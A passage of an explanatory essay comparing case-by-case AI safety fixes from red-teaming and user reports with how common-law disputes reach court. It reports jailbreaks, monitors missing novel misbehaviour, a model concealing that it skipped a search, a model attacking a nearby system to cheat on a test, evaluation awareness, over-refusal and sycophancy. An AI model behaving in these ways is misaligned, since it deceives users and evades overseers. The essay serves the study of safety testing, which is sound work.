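# Does fixing AI behaviour on adversarially selected cases lead to good behaviour in general?

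## What is the question, and why compare AI training with common law?

Companies that develop AI language models correct their models' behaviour largely case by case. Somebody finds a request that draws a harmful answer, the developer changes the model so that the request no longer draws that answer, and the search begins again. Many of these cases come from people trying to make the model misbehave, and others come from users annoyed enough to complain. They look little like the requests a model usually answers. Statisticians call a systematic difference between the observed cases and all cases a selection effect. The question is whether correcting a model on such cases makes it behave well in general.

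Common-law judges have long had a similar problem, because they build general rules from whichever disputes people bring to court. Economists have argued for about fifty years over whether the rules get better.

In an invented but typical case, a tester asks a chatbot to play a retired chemist in a story and, over several turns, coaxes the character into explaining how to make a poison gas. The developer writes a refusal as the correct answer and trains the model on it. The next version refuses the tester, but it also refuses a novelist who wants a scene in which an old chemist reminisces about work, with no recipe.

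The first half of that story has real counterparts. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Microsoft, 2024) reports that a small model, Phi-3.5-MoE, typically refused direct requests for harmful content and withstood common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. But a role-play spread over several turns still drew sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech from it in all four languages tested. The novelist's half of the story is an example of over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Nobody at the company in the story wrote the rule against fictional chemists, which the model learned from its training examples.

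### The find-and-fix cycle

Developers differ in the details, but the find-and-fix cycle usually runs like this:

1. Someone finds a failure. Testers may have gone looking for it, which is red-teaming, or it may arrive through a user report, monitoring or the press. A failure that reaches the people able to fix it is a surfaced failure.
2. Staff sort the failures by how much harm each could do and how easily others could repeat it.
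3. Someone decides what the model should have answered. This target answer may be a refusal, a partial answer or a safer version of the full one.
4. The developer trains the model on examples of the target answer (safety fine-tuning), or puts a filter around the model that blocks the request or the reply.
5. The developer reruns older tests to see whether the repair worked and whether it broke anything else.
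6. The new version goes out, and the search resumes on that.

Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 models and called it a "break-fix" cycle. The training team combined public safety datasets, improved in part with new answers from GPT-4, with its own datasets targeting risks the red team had reported. It trained several candidate models, scored them on automatic tests and passed the best to the red team, which worked independently and posed as two kinds of user. One had little skill and simply asked for something harmful. The other used encodings, published jailbreaks or a slow escalation from innocent questions. The red team's findings shaped the next round of training.

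After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of the red team's prompts. This is a real improvement, but on a narrow test. The red team had written those prompts to provoke harm, and Microsoft notes that this inflates the percentages of harmful content both before and after training. The same team's findings had also guided the training.

Software can now run much of the loop. In each round, the system described in *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) attacks the current model with several methods, searches for a training recipe that repairs the weaknesses, tries candidates at small scale, and then retrains the model in full. An update can replace the old model only if it preserves instruction-following and the model's answers to harmless requests. Among the updates that meet this condition, the system chooses the one with the largest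 safety gain.

### How judges make law out of disputes

Common law is the law that judges make through their decisions in particular disputes, which bind or guide later courts. Most disputes never reach a decision because the parties settle, meaning one pays the other to drop the matter. *AI and the law* (2024) sets out the standard model of that choice with two characters. Quincy, the plaintiff, suspects that Genevieve, a car dealer, was careless, and wants to recover his costs. He will accept no less than what he expects to get from a trial, which is his estimated chance of winning times the award, minus his legal costs. Genevieve will pay up to what she expects a trial to cost her, which is her own estimate of his chance of winning times the award, plus her legal costs.

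Suppose the award would be $10,000 and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. If both put Quincy's chance of winning at 50%, he will accept $4,000 or more and she will pay up to $6,000, so they can settle. If he thinks it is 80% and she thinks it is 30%, he wants at least $7,000, she offers at most $4,000, and they go to court. Judges therefore see an unrepresentative selection of disputes, and only litigated cases can change the law, as Rubin (1998) points out in *Judge Made Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of judge-made law.

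Once a case goes to trial, the judge looks for guidance in statutes and precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) adopts an old definition of precedents as earlier decisions that can serve as "an example or rule for subsequent cases". The judge looks for the pattern in these decisions, extends it to the new facts and gives her reasons. Her decision then becomes a precedent too. If the precedents support several extensions equally well, she has to choose on grounds such as justice or good policy.

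The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, pushchairs, an ambulance responding to a heart attack, or an army truck that someone wants to mount as a memorial. Caputo's earlier paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), describes how courts fill in such a rule one dispute at a time, until their decisions form a map of what it means. The decision standard is the line on that map between the facts on which the plaintiff wins and the facts on which the defendant wins.

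A later court that dislikes a precedent can distinguish it by holding that the new facts differ in a way that matters, for example that the ambulance is a vehicle but is on an emergency call. Or, if it has the authority, the court can overrule the precedent and replace the rule. In 1969 the US Supreme Court replaced its "clear and present danger" test for punishing speech with "imminent lawless action". That was constitutional law, but precedent works in much the same way there. Scholars disagree about whether this process moves the law towards efficient rules, the ones with the lowest total cost of harm, precaution and litigation. Rubin, who had helped to start that debate, concluded that nobody had definitively shown a mechanism that would do so.

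### Where the two processes match, and where they don't

| In a common-law court | In the find-and-fix cycle | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute | A surfaced failure | A dispute has two sides; a failure report often has one |
| The litigant | The tester or user who finds the failure | A litigant wants to win; a tester wants to find something |
| Settlement | A failure that someone meets and never reports | Settling parties know they had a dispute; a user may not notice a failure |
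| The judge | The developer | The developer can go looking for cases |
| The ruling | The fix | A ruling comes with reasons; training changes numbers inside a model |
| Precedent | Training examples from earlier fixes | Later training can erase an earlier fix |
| Distinguishing | Harmless look-alikes with helpful target answers | The developer cannot be sure which difference the model picks up |
| Overruling | New target answers and retraining | Traces of the old training may remain |

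Testers do resemble litigants in one important way, since both choose which cases to pursue. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, warns that testers who choose freely may drift towards familiar or easily exploitable weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identifiable harms can make this worse.

The comparison is weakest on how a decision spreads to new cases. A judge gives written reasons, which later judges can dispute or limit to the facts of the original case. A developer who fine-tunes a model supplies examples, and can tell what general rule the model has learned only from how it then behaves. Caputo, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, observes that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, so the outcome depends on which similarities count. For the chemist prompt, the developer had the recipe in mind, but the similarity that counts might instead be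 the fictional frame or the mention of a chemist. Caputo also cites evidence that training a model to be malign in one context can bring out related traits in others. A fix might spread as widely, and not necessarily only in the way the developer intended.

Fixes can also lapse without anyone overruling them. The Safin Team argue for redesigning the model itself, partly because ordinary models keep safety training in the same parameters as everything else, so later updates overwrite it.

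Developers can't control the skew in which failures surface. Unlike judges, however, they can add cases of their own. Judges can decide only the cases that come before them, and American federal courts may not even give advisory opinions, which are rulings on questions that nobody has litigated. A developer who has just fixed the chemist prompt can write five hundred innocent scenes about chemists and train on those too.

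### Three meanings of "converge to good behaviour"

A model's failure rate is the sum, over all possible requests, of how often each request comes times the chance that the model answers it badly. Improvement can therefore mean three different things, depending on who sends the requests and what counts as a bad answer.

"Good behaviour in general" can mean three things. The first is fewer failures in ordinary use, where everyday traffic determines how often each kind of request appears. The second is fewer failures under attack, where someone searches for a weak spot and then uses it repeatedly. This is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts in a test set that obtain a harmful answer. The third is a stable policy that people would endorse on reflection, after considering both the novelist and the poisoner who might make the same request. This third meaning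 concerns which answers count as bad, and it counts needless refusals as failures.

A model can do well on adversarial cases without behaving well in general. If it refused every request, it would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends on the testing as well as the model, including how testers elicit and score answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample, so a test predicts behaviour in deployment only if its inputs represent deployment.

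Most of the headline figures concern attacks. Attacks on Safin-1.5 succeeded 14% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 82% for its predecessor, and about 32% of the time on another, compared with 65%. However, the new version changed the model's architecture as well as its training. *ARES* (2026), which describes another automated repair method, reports that red-teaming found failures at a rate of 63.5% before the repair and 4.3% in a second round afterwards. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and *ARES* argues that trying to eliminate them typically makes a model over-cautious. Attack figures are of little use for judging these cases, because people could disagree about what the model should do.

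Hostile cases are more than a distortion, though, because real attackers exist and don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that hardly any ordinary user would type becomes common once somebody posts it online, and it then works on every copy of the model. The jailbreaks that Microsoft's testers tried on Phi-3 were already named and public. No software can be guaranteed to withstand every attack, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, argues that repeated rounds of attack and repair can raise an attacker's costs. It adds that a repair may introduce new risks.

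Hostile search can also reveal things that passive sampling could detect only with an impractical number of prompts. Suppose a tester wants to tell a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. By Kaur's arithmetic, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. If an attack succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time and against safe ones 10% of the time, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the passive test. These numbers are illustrative, and an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence of safety when it fails. Still, a developer who cares only about ordinary users might hire attackers because a few informative attacks can replace thousands of ordinary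 prompts.

### Who has compared alignment with case law

Lawyers and computer scientists have made this comparison before, mostly for another purpose. They propose case law as a method for telling a model what to do, a problem the field calls alignment. Caputo argues that judges extend patterns from precedent much as models extend patterns from training data, and that both need some further guide when the past supports several answers.

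The most detailed proposal is an older one, *Case Repositories* by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), which began with legal questions, some of them from an online advice forum. By Caputo's account, legal experts compared several possible AI responses to each question and explained which facts would change their preference, such as the age of the people involved. A language model then generated variants of each case by altering those facts, and members of the public judged the responses to the variants. The team had not yet trained a model on the result when Caputo wrote. Caputo's main objection is that experts decide in advance which differences matter, while a collection large enough to let a model discover them unaided would have to cover almost everything. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, place such work within one of three routes from law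 to AI design, and caution that AI systems cannot yet effectively make the complex normative judgments it requires.

In these proposals, somebody picks the cases with care, but many of the cases in the find-and-fix cycle come from people with other aims. A smaller, more mathematical literature comes closer to that situation. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) builds on a formal correspondence between legal reasoning from past cases and classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, treat the legal system as a learning algorithm and find that when going to court costs too much relative to the benefit, errors persist in the cases that settle. The closest match is *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which models a lower court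 that learns its rule from a higher court's decisions while a litigant with an agenda picks which cases the higher court hears. The lower court can learn the wrong rule even if every one of those decisions is correct by the higher court's standards.

Economists have a theory of which disputes reach court, but nobody appears to have applied it to red-teaming. The comparison is therefore an analogy, and it could fail. If it holds, knowing who reports the failures and what else the developer looks at should help predict where fixes will affect cases they shouldn't and where they will miss cases they should cover. If models generalise from their fixes in ways that have no parallel in courts, the legal literature will offer little more than vocabulary.

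## Which disputes reach a court?

Quincy and the car dealer went to court because they disagreed too much about his chances of winning. The standard view, from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), is that close disputes produce this much disagreement. They also predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, and that nobody could therefore learn much about the law by counting who won. Their basic idea, that trials are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, has held up much better than either prediction.

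### Why close cases go to trial

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) uses the example of a traffic accident in which the driver is liable if she was exceeding the speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Nobody knows her exact speed. She remembers glancing at the speedometer, the man she hit saw the car coming, and both have heard the witnesses, so each can usually estimate her speed to within 5 miles per hour.

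If she was driving at 50, she may think it was 45 and he may think it was 55. Both still expect him to win, so they can agree on a settlement. If she was driving at 30, she may think it was 25 and he may think it was 35. Each then expects to win, so the talks will probably fail.

Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line of this kind. A dispute's position, y, measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above the decision standard, y∗, which here is the speed limit. Both parties know y∗ but have to estimate y. The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd, where εp and εd are independent errors. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far off the estimates typically are.

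Each party turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win: Pp for the plaintiff and Pd for the defendant. J is the sum a court would award. A trial would cost the parties Cp and Cd, and settling would cost them Sp and Sd. As in Quincy's dispute, they go to trial if the plaintiff's minimum, PpJ − Cp + Sp, is higher than the defendant's maximum, PdJ + Cd − Sd. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, that condition becomes:

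Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The left side is the parties' disagreement. The right side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the award.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, work out how much a given disagreement about the facts matters at different points on the line. Let σ be 5 miles per hour. Suppose the plaintiff estimates the driver's speed at exactly 30, so he gives himself a 50% chance of winning. The driver's estimate is one standard deviation lower, at 25, so she gives him a 16% chance, 34 percentage points less. If both estimates are 10 miles per hour lower, at 20 and 15, he gives himself 2.2% and she gives him 0.1%. They still disagree about her speed by 5 miles per hour, but their estimates of his chances differ by only about 2 percentage points.

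If we take the sums from Quincy's dispute, a $10,000 award and trial costs of $1,000 each, and assume that settling costs nothing, (C − S)/J is 0.2, or 20 points. The parties who are 34 points apart go to trial because he wants at least $4,000 and she will pay at most $2,600. The parties who are 2 points apart settle because he would accept any amount and she would pay up to about $1,000 to avoid the trial.

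That second settlement is a little odd, because the plaintiff wouldn't really spend $1,000 on a 2% chance of $10,000, so the driver could refuse to pay anything. The original model assumes that a plaintiff's threat to go to trial is always credible. Klerman and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the cases that go to trial are still mostly close ones.

Even a close case usually settles. Half the time the plaintiff's estimate of the speed is lower than the driver's own, and sometimes it is higher but not by enough to lead to a trial. With these numbers, a driver who was going exactly 30 ends up in court 32% of the time. At 20 or 40 the chance is about 9%, and at 50 it is below one in a thousand.

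The 50% prediction follows if the parties get better at estimating. As σ shrinks, so does the band of speeds that can lead to a trial, until it covers only drivers within a fraction of a mile per hour of the limit. Even if most drivers who hit people are speeding badly, a band that narrow holds about as many drivers above the limit as below it, so plaintiffs win about half the trials.

This assumes that the driver stands to lose exactly what the plaintiff stands to gain. Suppose she drives a taxi and would also lose $10,000 of future work if she lost in court. At a 16% chance of losing, she will now pay up to about $4,200 to settle. The plaintiff will still accept $4,000, so the case that went to trial before now settles. Defendants who have more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain will settle risky cases and fight the ones that look safe, so they should win more than half of their trials.

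### Which of the claims are true

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. Full proofs came 32 years later, when Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, examined each claim separately. They left out the claim about inferring the law from win rates, which they had already shown to be false in general in a 2014 article.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
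| Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes | True in this model and in nearly every other |
| As the parties' predictions improve, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, whatever the mix of disputes | True in this model if stakes are equal; false in models where only one side has private information |
| The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties predict very accurately; otherwise it depends on the mix of disputes |
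| As predictions improve, the side with more at stake comes to win more than half | True in this model; apparently nobody has checked it where one side knows more |
| Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law | False under a wide range of plausible assumptions |

Parties who predicted perfectly would never go to trial, so the 50% figure is a limit that no court system can reach. Priest and Klein thought American courts were very near it, because about 1% of cases went to trial and they assumed the other 99% had settled. But judges throw out or decide many cases before trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. One of their sources is *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009), which uses about 3,300 federal cases from two districts. For the newest count, *Settlement as Construct* (2024), Alexander, Dahlberg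 and Tucker trained software on 11 million entries in federal court records and found that the parties had resolved about 57% of cases themselves, in whole or in part. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20% or less.

Priest and Klein also had a poor basis for their estimate of the extra cost of a trial. They set (C − S)/J at one third because American injury lawyers usually take a third of what the client wins. But these lawyers take the same third of a settlement, so the fee doesn't measure the extra cost of a trial, and it leaves out the defendant's costs. According to Klerman and Lee, these two mistakes led Priest and Klein to think that parties predict trial outcomes more accurately than they do.

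Game theorists object instead that the parties in this model never talk to each other. If the driver and the man she hit honestly pooled their evidence, they should reach one shared estimate and settle every time. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear what would lead either of them to be honest. They add that the model can also describe people who simply hold different beliefs, know that they do, and agree to disagree.

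### When one side knows more

Other economists base the theory on private information. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models a dispute in which one party, usually the defendant, knows how likely the plaintiff is to win and the other doesn't. The plaintiff knows only the range of defendants he might face, and he makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand.

Suppose defendants' chances of losing range evenly from 0 to 100%, with the same $10,000 award and $1,000 costs. A defendant will pay if the demand is less than what she expects to lose at trial, which is her chance of losing times $10,000, plus $1,000 in costs. The plaintiff's best demand is $9,000. Defendants who are more than 80% likely to lose pay it, and everyone else goes to court. Plaintiffs then win 40% of the trials. They would have won 90% of the disputes that settled, and 50% of all disputes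 if every one had gone to trial.

Here a defendant who knows she will win has no reason to pay $9,000, so the trials include the plaintiff's most hopeless cases and aren't especially close. If the plaintiff has the private information instead, the trials include cases he is certain to win. Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted that plaintiffs should generally win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs do.

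*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000) presents a later model that starts before the accident, when people decide whether to take care. Only the defendant knows whether she did. Careless defendants may make low offers to pass for careful ones, so plaintiffs reject some low offers to discourage this, and some careful defendants end up in court. Careless defendants settle more often, so careful ones are overrepresented at trial. Plaintiffs generally win less than half of trials, although they may win more if the sums are small and most people are careless.

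In this model, there would be no trials if everyone took care or if nobody did, because no defendant could be mistaken for another kind. If courts began finding innocent defendants liable more often, plaintiffs could win a smaller share of trials, because careless defendants might settle more often, leaving a larger share of innocent defendants at trial.

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used a simple model in which one side knows more than the other to prove that plaintiffs could win any share of trials, whatever share of the settled cases they would have won. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, showed that any win rate remains possible without this difference in information, even when the two sides' beliefs follow the same pattern and are almost perfectly accurate. Priest and Klein's 50% win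 rate therefore requires rather special conditions.

In most real disputes, each side knows something the other doesn't. An employee who sues for discrimination knows how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows how her work compared with her colleagues'. When Klerman and colleagues modelled disputes like this, the cases that went to trial were again mostly close ones. But when one side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that side won more than half the trials, because it could use its bargaining power to settle nearly all the cases it was likely to lose.

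### What happened in real disputes

Researchers can observe selection directly only if they know how the settled cases would have come out, and they almost never do. Medical malpractice is a partial exception because insurers keep detailed files. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judge whether a medical error had caused the injury. The share that went to trial was 10% for claims that involved an error and 23% for those that didn't. Claims without an error were 37% of the total but, on these figures, more than half of the trials. Patients won only 21% of the verdicts, although 61% of the claims resolved out of court ended in a payment.

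The reviewers could see how each claim had ended. A physician who knows that a jury cleared a colleague may be more likely to find no error, which would exaggerate the gap. They were told to ignore the outcome, though, and hindsight alone seems unlikely to produce a difference this large.

Medieval England provides an even better test. In the thirteenth century, victims prosecuted many crimes themselves and could drop the case in return for a payment. After 1239, royal judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the parties had settled. The jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already, so they didn't need the victim to present a case. In 1247, John son of Benedict told the judges that he no longer wanted to prosecute Ivo Quarel, who had struck him on the head with a hatchet and then framed him for theft. The jurors reported that the two had settled and found Ivo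 guilty anyway. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

*The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) collects the verdicts in such cases up to the early 1260s. Of the defendants who had settled, juries found 82% guilty as charged, compared with 37% of those who had fought the case. Klerman and Lee's survey reverses these two figures, which would imply that guilty defendants tended to go to trial. Where the victim had given up without a settlement, juries declared 74% of the accused innocent. Guilty defendants therefore tended to settle, and victims tended to abandon hopeless prosecutions.

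Jurors may have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt, and many records lack a verdict or don't show whether the parties settled. Klerman still finds a large difference under the most plausible assumptions about the missing information.

Neither study shows why the guilty settled. In both settings the defendant probably had more at stake than the accuser, since doctors have reputations to protect, and a convicted defendant in 1247 paid a fine to the king while the victim received nothing. But the defendants also probably knew better than their accusers what they had done. Priest and Klein's account of unequal stakes and the account based on unequal information therefore predict the same result here. Klerman and Lee describe a more direct test of stakes, by Kessler and colleagues, in which plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower when defendants had more to lose, a result of borderline statistical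 significance.

Comparing groups of cases that often go to trial with groups that rarely do might separate the two accounts. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, made this comparison across types of case and individual judges. Where only about one case in ten went to trial, plaintiffs won very nearly half of the trials. Where trials were common, win rates were far from half, some well above and some well below, as Priest and Klein's theory predicts. Waldfogel also inferred that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases and defendants had more at stake in injury cases, but those estimates depend on the theory being correct.

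Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, repeated the exercise with about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of cases settle. They too found support for the 50% prediction, and they rejected the idea that unequal information pushes win rates away from half as trials become rarer. They concluded "very tentatively" that over-optimism may explain more trials than private information held by one side does. Most studies that test only whether plaintiffs win half of all trials find that they don't, but this is weak evidence against the theory because real courts are far from the limiting case in which it predicts 50%.

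One data set shows hardly any selection. In New York City, lawyers working for a share of the winnings file confidential statements when a case closes, recording the amount whether it came from a settlement or a court. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), Helland, Klerman and Lee found that the average settlement was almost the same as the average trial result, counting trials the plaintiff lost as zero, and that the spread of amounts was similar too. Selection might be absent there, but the article also shows that suitably generalised selection models can fit the data. Amounts of money are an indirect guide to merit, since a weak claim for a terrible injury and a strong claim for a minor one can be worth the same.

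The claim that nothing can be learned about the law from win rates has fared worst. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, by Siegelman and Donohue. They reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession bring weaker discrimination cases because they can't easily find other work. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, whereas they would have won just as often as in good times if selection completely hid the quality of cases. Gelbach accepts that win rates can carry information but thinks Klerman and Lee are too hopeful about using it. If the law moves in plaintiffs' favour, defendants may settle more of the cases they would now lose, and the win rate at trial could stay the same or even fall. The conditions that rule this out are very hard to check from outside.

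A judge who saw only malpractice trials would think too well of doctors, because many of the cases involving the worst mistakes would have settled before trial. If patients knew more than doctors and had more at stake, the judge would probably think too badly of doctors instead. The same reasoning should apply to reports of AI failures. They are very unlikely to be a fair sample, but nobody can tell whether they make AI look better or worse than it is without knowing what the people who report them can see and what they stand to gain.

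## Which AI failures reach the people who fix them?

Before a developer can fix a failure, somebody usually has to notice it and report it. People notice some kinds of failure much more easily than others and have more reason to report them.

### Sixty reports from a million conversations

Suppose that over a million conversations a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless requests. People report half of the harmful answers because they are shocking, but only one in a thousand of the refusals, which are just annoying.

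| | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| In a million conversations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share that people report | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reports in the developer's queue | 50 | 10 |

Refusals are 100 times as common as harmful answers, but the queue contains five times as many reports of harmful answers as of refusals. Counting reports therefore gets the ratio wrong by a factor of 500, because a harmful answer is 500 times as likely to be reported. Report counts are just as misleading about changes between versions. If the next version wrongly refuses another 10,000 requests, the queue gains ten reports, the same number it would gain from 20 more harmful answers.

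One reply is that the developer should weigh failures by harm rather than count them. A refusal wastes a few minutes of a novelist's time, while a recipe for poison gas could kill people. If a harmful answer is 500 times as bad as a refusal, a developer who gives every report equal attention divides its effort in proportion to the total harm. But the ratio is probably much higher than 500 for a working poison recipe, and it is much lower for a rude joke.

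So severity may well justify working on the harmful answers first. But the figure of 500 came from users' habits and would be different for another pair of failures. The developer needs to know both how bad a refusal is and how many there are to decide whether to accept a fix that prevents 20 harmful answers and causes 2,000 more refusals.

Most of the 9,990 users who got a wrongful refusal and didn't report it probably reworded the request or gave up. They resemble people who settle a lawsuit, since they had a grievance and found it easier not to pursue it. But a defendant who settles knows about the claim, whereas the developer may never learn that these users were unhappy. Reporting may also select for the opposite kind of case. In Priest and Klein's model, the clear cases settle and the close ones go to trial, but a user is presumably more likely to report an outrageous answer than a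 debatable one.

Some AI failures are unlike any dispute because neither side notices them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A user who got the right answer but was misled about its source had no apparent reason to complain. People who seek something harmful from a model and get it do notice the failure, but they don't complain either.

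### People and programs that go looking

Human red teams can look for failures without waiting for complaints, but they tend to find a disproportionate number that are quick to produce. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early exercises. Testers recruited online or at live events had little time and typically kept to kinds of harm that were easy to trigger, so they may not have tested harder ones. Subject experts explored other risks in more detail, but the risks they covered depended on which experts the company had picked.

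Professional testers are short of time too. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practising red-teamer, gives an example from computer security. A tester could spend a whole exercise on whether a model will help with one type of attack and learn nothing about whether it will help build a fake login page, or could try a little of everything and understand none of it well. The essay still defends red-teaming as one of the few ways to discover risks that nobody had thought of.

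The failures that testers find depend as much on their instructions as on how long they have. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month, concentrating on universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI also showed them the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations, which real attackers can't see. This presumably helped them find weaknesses that would take an outsider much longer to find, but it wouldn't have helped them find bad medical advice given to someone who asked politely.

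Automated search saves labour but finds only the kinds of failure its operators set it up to score. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one let an attacker get past every safeguard and solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, an attacker using the same jailbreak could solve none of the tasks.

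Searches like this can turn up many strange prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that some of the failures they find are too rare ever to come up in practice. A search can also miss failures that matter, because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck before reaching the worst case.

A prompt that can produce a harmful answer may not do so on the first try, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal, but one who tries it 64 times has a 47% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found that attacks on a small open model succeeded more often as the number of answers per prompt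 grew. They argue that searching over prompts gives no systematic guarantee of covering the possible failures.

Companies also pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties, whose rules affect which failures they hear about. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, including those that produce only rude language or information easily found with a search engine. But it also runs private programmes for particular dangers, and in one it has doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Its separate bounty for security bugs excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but provides an email address for reporting them.

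These rules are sensible for a company that doesn't want to pay for thousands of reports of rude jokes. They also mean that the money goes to dramatic failures that a researcher can demonstrate on demand. A novelist would earn nothing for reporting that a model refused to write an old chemist's reminiscences, because that refusal isn't a universal jailbreak.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they usually test for a particular concern and have little time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with the model. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

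The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, acknowledged that its own tests of Astra covered "a small band of undesired behaviors". Its testers can be very effective within such a narrow range. They found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

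### What users, monitors and journalists pick up

Users report the errors they can recognise. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users flagged a mistake, and it warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test probably also underrepresents mistakes on subjects that users know little about, although users who know little depend most on the answer. To flag a false statement about tax law, for example, a user has to know or suspect that it is false.

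More users rate answers than complain about them, because rating is easier. But a thumbs-up only shows that a user liked the answer, which may still be bad.

Monitoring software reads conversations whether or not anyone complains, and it is best at finding the kinds of failure its instructions describe. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its own staff use scores misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases that score 3 or 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. Researchers removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on known cases of it. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases that should have scored 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them.

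More than half of the serious failures of an unfamiliar kind would therefore have scored too low to reach the main human review. OpenAI was developing further stages to show people unusual cases with low scores. Until those stages work, the monitor will tend to find more examples of the kinds of failure the company already knows about.

The press presumably over-reports single dramatic incidents, because journalists need a story, and ten thousand people each having to reword a question isn't one. A well-known incident can also shape testing long afterwards. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and centred on very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test in which a model attempts such exercises and could cheat by attacking a nearby system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system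 in 55% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted systems and so gives limited evidence about other tasks.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

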